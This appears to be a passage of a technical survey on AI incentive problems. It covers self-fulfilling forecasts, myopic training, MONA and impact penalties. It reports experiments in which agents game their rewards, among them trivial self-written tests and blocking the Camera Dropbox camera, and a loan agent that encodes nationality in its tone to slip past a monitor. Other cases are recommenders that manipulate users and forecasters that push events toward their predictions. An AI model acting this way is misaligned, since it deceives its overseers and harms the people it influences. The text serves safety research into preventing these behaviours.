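The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that the influence slope α is zero, so α is the size of the error here. Writing x for p − p*, the expected quadratic score is

−p*(1 − p*) + α(2p* − 1)x − (1 − 2α)x²

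For α below one half this is a downward-curving parabola, and its peak is at

p = p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2α))

unless that exceeds 1, in which case the best report is 1.

| Influence slope α | Best-scoring report | True probability | Error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
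| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When influence is weak, the forecaster exaggerates slightly and gains almost nothing. At α = 0.1, its expected score rises from −0.2100 to −0.2095. A curved penalty produces this gradual response.

Stronger influence flattens the parabola, because exaggerated reports do more to bring about the event they predict. At α = 0.375 and above, the forecaster reports that the event is certain. Beyond that point its error shrinks as its influence grows, so anyone who judged it by accuracy would think it was improving, even while it pushed the event's probability from 70% to 97%.

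The change can also be abrupt. If p* is 0.5, an honest report is optimal when α is below 1/2, but the best reports are 0 and 1 when α is above 1/2. If p* is 0.9, the forecaster already reports 1 once α reaches 1/6.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, leads to less extreme reports. With p* = 0.7, the best report is about 0.83 at α = 0.375 and 0.90 at α = 0.5. The best report never reaches 1 while the event might still fail to happen, because a forecast of 1 would score negative infinity if it were wrong.

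### The bound on the error

For more general responses, let f(p) be the true probabilities after the forecaster has reported p. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / κ

The left side is the distance between the report and the truth. The constants are:

- L_f is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the report. In the example it is α.
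- L_G is the most that an honest forecaster's expected score can rise per unit of change in the true probabilities. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, an honest forecaster expects −p(1 − p). The slope of this is 2p − 1, so L_G is 1.
- κ is how fast the marginal cost of misreporting rises with the size of the misreport. For the quadratic score it is 2. (The paper writes γ, which stands for the discount factor elsewhere in these pages.)

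At the best report, exaggerating slightly more must lose the forecaster at least as much as it gains, or the forecaster would exaggerate further. If the report lies strictly between the extremes, the marginal loss and gain are equal. The marginal loss is at least κ times the current error, and the marginal gain from influence is at most L_f · L_G, so the error is at most L_f · L_G / κ.

The bound depends on κ being positive. For the quadratic score, this means that, with the true probability held fixed, the expected score is strongly concave in the report (it curves down at least as sharply as some parabola). Halving the influence then halves the limit on the error.

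In the example, the bound on the error is α/2. Using the slope at the chosen report instead of the steepest slope gives α|p − ½|, which equals the error in the table until the report reaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues divide the bound by 1 − L_f to get a limit on how far the report can be from the self-consistent forecast. That limit is 0.056 at α = 0.1 but 4.5 at α = 0.9, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

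They also prove that exact honesty is almost never optimal. Near a self-consistent forecast, the score lost by misreporting grows with the square of the misreport, but the score gained grows in direct proportion to it, so a tiny misreport raises the expected score unless the gain happens to be zero. The gain is zero only by coincidence, such as when the self-consistent forecast is exactly one half under the quadratic score. If the response f is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, this coincidence has probability zero for forecasts strictly between 0 and 1.

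In their simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors matched the bound for slopes up to one half. They then generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The distance between the best report and the truth averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. The bound was usually much larger than the actual error, by 0.40 on average. The error correlated more strongly with the self-consistent forecast's distance from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). But these responses were random, so we can't infer from the averages how large the errors of real forecasters would be.

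The influence slope may well increase as AI forecasts improve. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that AI forecasts will influence society more as they approach the level of the best human forecasters. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that AI trading systems make reactions to published market probabilities faster, more widespread and more alike. A forecaster that is nearly honest today could therefore start to exaggerate heavily, even if its scoring rule stays the same.

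### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

With two outcomes, designers who know a limit on L_f can in principle choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error below any given tolerance. Oesterheld and colleagues do this by making the slope of the honest score proportional to e^(kp). The error is then at most α/k.

The drawback is that accuracy matters far more for some probabilities than for others. Keeping the error within 0.01 at α = 0.5 requires k = 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 4,000 times as large near two thirds as near one half, so a model trained on this score could be inaccurate about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the importance of accuracy varies exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee.

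With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given L_f. The forecaster can shift probability among the outcomes in a direction that barely changes the honest score, while people's reactions move the true probabilities in a direction that raises it. No such direction exists with only two outcomes. For weak influence, the proof gives an unavoidable error of about 0.013 · L_f, which is small, but the choice of scoring rule alone cannot eliminate it.

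### Auditing the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for misreporting. The chance that an audit catches the forecaster grows with the square of the distance between its report and p*, so the expected fine is (a/2)(p − p*)², where a combines the size of the fine and the thoroughness of the audits. Under the quadratic score, the best report becomes

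p = p* + α(2p* − 1) / (a + 2 − 4α)

again cut off at 0 and 1. With p* = 0.7 and α = 0.375, setting a = 2 brings the report down from 1 to 0.76. Bringing it down to 0.71 takes a = 14.5. If the chance of being caught equals the squared distance, that means a fine of 7.25, when the worst possible forecast loses only 1 under the scoring rule.

No finite fine makes the forecaster exactly honest under a strictly proper score, except at special values such as one half, because the expected fine is also flat around the honest report. Chan proposes giving the forecaster a constant score, so that it gains nothing from influence and only has to avoid fines. This resembles paying a human expert a salary and checking their work. Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an AI system. The audits also assume, as Chan acknowledges, that someone can tell how far a report is from p*, in which case the forecaster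 would hardly be needed.

### Taking certainty out of the score

Another remedy removes the part of the score that rewards certainty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes estimating the distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, and scoring the forecaster on that alone. In the quadratic score, this leaves only (p − q)², so the forecaster no longer gains by making the event more certain. But the estimator needs at least two outcomes produced under the same conditions, so it can't be used for one-off events.

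Forecasters can also make conditional predictions, such as how much the climate will warm under each of several emissions policies. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy people choose, a correct conditional forecast always exists, but the forecaster can still manipulate the choice. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the user takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a quadratic score of −0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the better option, the user picks the worse one and the expected score improves to about −0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the user never tries the better option.

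*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this by having two or more forecasters compete, and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering the user towards a more predictable option then raises all the forecasters' scores equally, so it gives none of them an advantage. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way became more accurate and the simulated user did better. Models trained on the ordinary score learned to steer the user, and their accuracy across all the actions fell. Competition also removed manipulation a model had already learned. The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, though one version of the experiment allowed their predictions to differ.

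### Training for self-consistency

A different training method can also remove the incentive, even with the same scoring rule. Suppose developers publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and retrain the model to match that frequency. With α = 0.375, a forecast that starts at 1 moves to 0.8125, then 0.742, then 0.716, and approaches 0.7. Each round treats the observed outcomes as fixed, so it corrects the forecast's error without rewarding the forecaster for influencing the event.

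Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes works the same way, and under suitable conditions it leads to self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods, which reinforce forecasts that scored well, instead lead to the forecast that scores best. Q-learning does too, and a search over training settings that keeps the best-scoring model can do the same.

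In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a forecaster whose training never uses the consequences of its published forecasts as a signal. Developers also must not use accuracy after release to choose between saved versions of the model. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

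How much a small breach matters depends on the influence slope. At α = 0.1, developers comparing an honest version with a best-scoring one on events like the 70% example would need about 2.4 million forecasts from each to detect the difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% level). At α = 0.375, they would need fewer than 3,000 from each. Selection by live accuracy therefore favours the best-scoring version only faintly when influence is weak, but the pressure becomes strong as influence grows.

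Hudson warns that even with safe training, a model might learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, or might learn from historical data and start to exploit its influence only after release.

### When several forecasts would come true

Self-consistency doesn't always settle what to forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the true probability of a run becomes

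p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each match the probability that results. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. A forecaster that maximises the expected quadratic score forecasts a 100% chance of a run, which makes the true probability 94.6%. Its expected score is −0.054, higher than the −0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%. Safe training removes the incentive to cause a run, but the probability of a run may still depend on where training began.

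A self-consistent forecast can also be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond, but also shows that these forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if everyone decided what to do by tossing a coin when told the odds were 50%, a forecast of 50% for everyone would be self-consistent, even if their behaviour had been entirely predictable before the forecast.

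*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Bengio and colleagues would give that choice to separate software whose explicit criteria people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system report a set of answers instead of picking one. Its forecasts would still influence people, but it could no longer exploit a choice between prophecies.

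## Agents meant to care only about the present step

Manipulation often means giving up some reward now to get more later. A recommender that chooses today's posts to change someone's opinions may lose a few clicks now and gain extra clicks for months afterwards. If training counts only the reward of the present step, the agent is penalised for the lost clicks and gets no credit for the later ones. Designers can therefore discourage every kind of manipulation whose benefit comes later, without listing the delicate states or predicting what people would have thought if left alone.

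### The discount at which tampering pays

Suppose that tampering costs the agent c now and earns it an extra g on every later step. Compared with honest behaviour, its value is

−c + gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + … = −c + gγ/(1 − γ)

which is positive when

γ > c/(c + g)

| Cost now (c) | Gain on each later step (g) | Tampering pays if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | γ > 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.1 | γ > 0.909 |
| 0 | Any positive amount | γ > 0 |

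A myopic agent has a discount factor γ of exactly zero, so the error here is the amount by which γ exceeds zero. The margin Δ is c, and for small γ the gain G is about g. A nearly myopic agent has no incentive to tamper if it would give up a lot of reward now for little later, but if tampering takes away no present reward, even the slightest concern for future gains is enough to favour it.

A longer delay before the payoff also helps, as long as the agent has to give something up to tamper. With c = 1 and g = 10, the threshold rises from 0.091 to about 0.70 if the payoff begins ten steps after the tampering instead of one. With c = 0, the threshold stays at zero however long the delay.

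The assumption that an agent is myopic may be slightly false even if designers set the discount factor γ to exactly zero. γ is a setting of one part of the training procedure, and other parts may optimise over a longer horizon.

### Incentives that are present but hidden

In their paper on hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they talk about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues an incentive if it behaves that way. It may not do so even when the incentive is revealed, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

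A recommender scored on accuracy would do better if users with unpredictable tastes left the site. This gives it an incentive to drive them away, but a learner that gets no information about how its recommendations affect who comes back will act as if the incentive didn't exist. A more familiar case is supervised learning, where a model would score better if it memorised the test set, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the test set away from it.

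Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive the training revealed.

One test is a prediction problem with no inputs. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error, so it should predict zero for both. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number has no randomness on the next step and is trivial to predict. A second prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected error on the current step. If the first number's variance is 1, it also reduces the expected error on the next step by 1, so a learner with a discount factor above 0.25 would benefit from doing this. Ordinary gradient descent, which treats each step separately, passed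 this test.

### A game against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the present step, while cooperating adds 1 to the reward of the next step. Cooperating therefore yields more discounted reward if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. (With c as the reward given up now and g as the reward gained later, the threshold is c/g rather than c/(c + g), because each act of cooperation raises the reward only once.) Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice made to change the future, including harmful ones such as manipulation, so an agent that is supposed to be myopic passes the test by defecting.

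Agents trained with γ = 0 by a simple policy-gradient method did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of selection they also used in their simulated recommender. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In this experiment, it also randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. The learners still trained with γ = 0, and the rewards did not change. Yet when populations were large and T was small, the agents often cooperated more than they defected. In the prediction test, too, large populations often learned to predict above 0.5.

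A calculation shows how selection can undo myopia. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p on every step. Its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

which rises from −0.5 for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. The gradient updates compare two actions on the same step, so they push p down. Selection compares whole learners, each living with the consequences of its own past, so it pushes p up. In effect, the outer loop of training doesn't discount the next step at all.

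Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the selection procedure with a gradient method that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced some cooperation even at T = 1, when it scores each learner on a single step, so a longer view can't explain the result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits the correlation between a learner's current action and its previous one. In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and selection copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5, less than the agents that kept cooperating, and selection overwrites it.

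### How Q-learning can fail without any selection

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and an ε-greedy policy, which took the action with the higher estimated reward nine times in ten and otherwise picked at random. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

If the agent's previous action had nothing to do with its present one, its estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, the averages of the two columns in the table of rewards. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action samples each column unevenly. When it cooperates, it has usually cooperated the step before and earns 0; when it defects, it has usually defected the step before and earns −0.5.

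The agent can then cycle between preferring cooperation and preferring defection. While it prefers to cooperate, its occasional random defections usually earn 0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting until it switches. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 a step and quickly lowers the estimate again. This settles where the two averages are equal, with the agent preferring defection about 6% of the time and cooperating on about 89% of steps, in line with the experiments. A similar problem affected the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, where a policy that changed during training linked two draws that were independent within each step.

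This result is more fragile than the figure of 3 out of 5 makes it look. It occurred only when the agent was given an artificial memory of defecting and losing 0.5, and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Agents without this special start always learned to defect. Of the 30 runs that used it, including the original five, 10 failed, and the failures lasted through runs of 50,000 steps. So Q-learning at γ = 0 can fail to be myopic, but these results give no reason to think it usually does. The result for population-based training needed no special start and is more worrying, because developers routinely select among trained systems, for instance by keeping the saved version that performed best with real users.

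### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy on each step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage when selection compares the learners. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

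Context swapping reduced cooperation and high predictions almost to their levels in training without selection, except in a population of 10 with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run also passed with context swapping.

Swapping failed in the simulated recommender, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later borrowed to test path-specific objectives. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed when combined with population-based training. Without that training, it mainly hindered learning. They had expected swapping to fail because it relies on the copies staying alike, but each copy's users change in different ways, so a recommender that suits one group may not suit the next.

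The recommender results also show that population-based training can find a hidden incentive. Over 20 trials, it made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. These patterns held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

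Krueger and colleagues then compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection changed their users less than those trained without it when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. A developer who tested an early, mediocre version could therefore conclude that selection made the system safer, which would be true of that version but not of one with accuracy above 60%.

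### When a short horizon creates the incentive

The objection so far has been that a myopic design may not produce a myopic agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that even perfect myopia leaves some incentives in place and creates others.

The paper describes three effects of a longer horizon. First, more kinds of influence become possible, since an agent can't learn a five-step manipulation from three-step episodes. Second, influence has more time to make up for the reward the agent gives up to exert it. Third, the agent takes into account any long-run harm that its influence does to its own reward.

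The second effect is the familiar reason for making agents myopic. In the paper's example, a man called Bob hates conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 the first time it shows him some, but this changes his tastes, so it gains 100 each time it shows him more. If leaving him alone earns nothing, converting Bob breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead over three. If the future is endless but discounted, converting him is worthwhile when the discount factor is above 0.5, because the initial loss c and the gain g at each later step are both 100.

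A longer horizon can reduce clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click now but makes the user trust the site less afterwards. An agent with a horizon of one step always shows clickbait, while a more far-sighted one avoids it because the lost trust would reduce its total reward. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. According to the paper, this change may create a worse problem, because an agent that looks far enough ahead to give up clickbait may also discover that it can make users addicted.

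The agent's behaviour also depends on whether its horizon ends at a fixed moment or moves forward with it. If training episodes have a fixed last step, the best policy shows honest news until that step and then shows clickbait, because there is no later reward to lose. An agent that replans on every step with a long enough horizon never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing honest news.

An incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

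| Horizon in steps | Total from influence | Total from leaving the person alone | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive they feared. The example is artificial, and the paper predicts that most real incentives will switch at most a few times as the horizon grows. But "shorter is safer" is still only a rule of thumb, and it can fail for any particular kind of influence.

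An agent can influence people and be rewarded for it within a single step. If people rate an interaction after it has changed their minds, a system that wants a good rating has reason to change their minds in ways that raise the rating, even if it cares only about the present step.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A purely myopic agent is also bad at anything that takes planning. MONA, a 2025 method from Farquhar and colleagues, supplies the missing foresight through the overseer's approval. The agent learns to take steps that the overseer expects to work out, but never learns from their actual results.

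MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. It doesn't address a single action that earns undeserved approval by itself, such as flattery. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward from later steps reinforce earlier ones.

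In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

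In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the applicant based on its own rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

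MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored well above that, although the monitor flagged almost nothing. They had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' score fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The team also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it through tone instead. The model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which made tone the easier method to find. It had not learned to hide nationality because of the monitor.

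The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box that the agent pushes into the hole earns 1, and each step costs 0.01. The designers want one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the data that the team released for agents with neural-network policies give these rates:

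| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To test whether approval merely steered the agent away from ever trying to block the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that already blocked it every time. The agent unlearned this in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, which is good evidence that the training had changed the agent's incentives.

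In a series of simulated auctions, the team expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it. The bidders tried several ways of colluding, but under both methods they settled into honest bidding.

### A sharp horizon and a discount

MONA can also use a horizon of M steps, between full myopia and ordinary training. The agent then counts the rewards within those M steps, plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up, and ignores everything later. A discount treats the future differently, as two made-up rewards illustrate. Suppose that to get either one, the agent must tamper in a way that lowers its current reward by 1.

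| Payoff from tampering | Delay | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value with a sharp horizon of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 steps | 0.375 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 steps | 9.8 | 0 |

The discounting agent passes up the small, early reward and tampers for the large, late one, while the agent with the sharp horizon tampers for the early one and ignores the late one. A discount never reduces a distant reward to zero, so a large enough reward can always outweigh the discount. A sharp horizon excludes later rewards of any size, but it doesn't protect against tampering that brings a reward within the horizon.

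Even the sharp cut-off doesn't completely remove the influence of rewards beyond the window. Farquhar and colleagues point out that those rewards influence what the agent will do on later steps, which in turn affects the rewards inside the present window. They expect this indirect influence to be more benign than direct optimisation but hard to predict.

The Camera Dropbox experiments used horizons from 1 step to the full 50. With perfect approval, a one-step agent did the task properly, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With random noise added to the approval, one-step agents often failed at the task, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without any hacking. With no approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval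 did.

The longest safe horizon depended on how long the hack took. In one variant, the agent needed one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Outside a toy environment, nobody knows the length of the shortest hack, so designers have to guess low. They also can't assume that performance improves steadily as they extend the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which a one-step agent happens to earn 91, the best possible score, and a two-step agent earns −91.

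Longer tasks do seem to give agents more opportunity for reward hacking in practice. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures reward hacking as a gap in percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on projects whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines. These figures compare projects of different sizes, so they don't show that training the agents over a shorter horizon would have helped.

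### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging plans without seeing how they turn out. Letting the overseer see results is an obvious way to improve its judgement, but it can bring back the incentive to manipulate or tamper.

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten application by whether a frozen copy of the model made the "correct" decision from it. The agent still trained on one step at a time, so it had no future self to coordinate with, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen copy. It encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, which swayed the copy's decisions.

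In this environment, even a very small dependence on results might be enough to give agents an incentive to encode nationality. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 even for the agents that did so, while encoding can raise the reward for decisions from 0.4 to as much as 1, a gain of 0.6. If the score for a summary included a share ε of the decision reward, encoding would therefore raise the total score once ε exceeded 0.002/0.6, or about 0.3%. The same threshold applies to γ, because a discount factor of 0.003 would also count that share of the next step's reward. The design therefore has almost no margin for error, although noise in training might hide such a small difference in reward.

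Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that overseers estimate how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what it does next. Using a prediction market to make the estimate is riskier, because traders might notice the coded nationality, foresee a high reward and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. Simulating the outcome is riskier still, and basing approval on the real outcome amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

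Overseers who can't look at an action's results must predict them well. If their approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA learns that policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA will miss good plans whose value no overseer can foresee, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to the experts watching. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

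In practice, much of the approval would come from trained models. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the first score minus the second. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. As Heath says, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and longer training could bring back either the competence or the hacking.

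## Penalties on impact that are slightly wrong

An agent that cares only about the present step can still do lasting damage on that step, for example by breaking a vase that stands in its way. Designers could write a penalty for broken vases, but they would need another for every other kind of damage. An impact penalty is a general substitute. It lowers the agent's reward for changing the world, whatever the change is, so that the agent looks for a way to do its task that disturbs little else. The reward on each step becomes

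r − λ·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has produced, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d is a measure of the difference, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a weighted penalty works better than a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable weight λ, the penalty outweighs the time saved by walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the reward for making the omelette.

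### Two measures of impact

An obvious way to measure an agent's impact is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one irreversible thing, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, this is γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states y:

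d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. A hundred broken vases cut off many more states than one does, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent never pursues them. They serve only to measure what it could achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn under the i-th function if it took action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

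λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The reasoning is that an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers meant but failed to write down.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP penalises gains as well. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages desirable changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes, which avoids this problem but may not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch.

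### What to compare the agent with

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the penalty counts every irreversible change in the world, including those the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, a behavior called interference.

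The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. That removes the agent's reason to interfere but gives it a reason to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for having saved it. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

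Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. With discounted relative reachability as the measure, the three baselines gave these results.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
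|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights (λ) from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best-performing one for each design, so a poor choice of λ doesn't explain the failures. In the sushi grid, the agent reaches its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it interferes by taking the dish, so even a tiny penalty with the wrong baseline makes interference the better choice.

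The stepwise baseline can fail too, by missing delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it several steps later, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline state by the time it breaks, so the agent isn't penalised for the breakage. To catch such effects, designers can simulate what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would follow if it did nothing from that step on.

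The comparison also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car has no impact. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a more general reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy meant it as a standard for judging performance. It would also make sense as a baseline for the car, although designers would have to predict what the human would do.

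### From small grids to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, one each for irreversible damage, collisions with a person, resistance to shutdown, offsetting and interference. AUP passed all five only when it combined the stepwise baseline, simulated futures and penalties for gains as well as losses. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate into a corner in the grid for irreversible damage.

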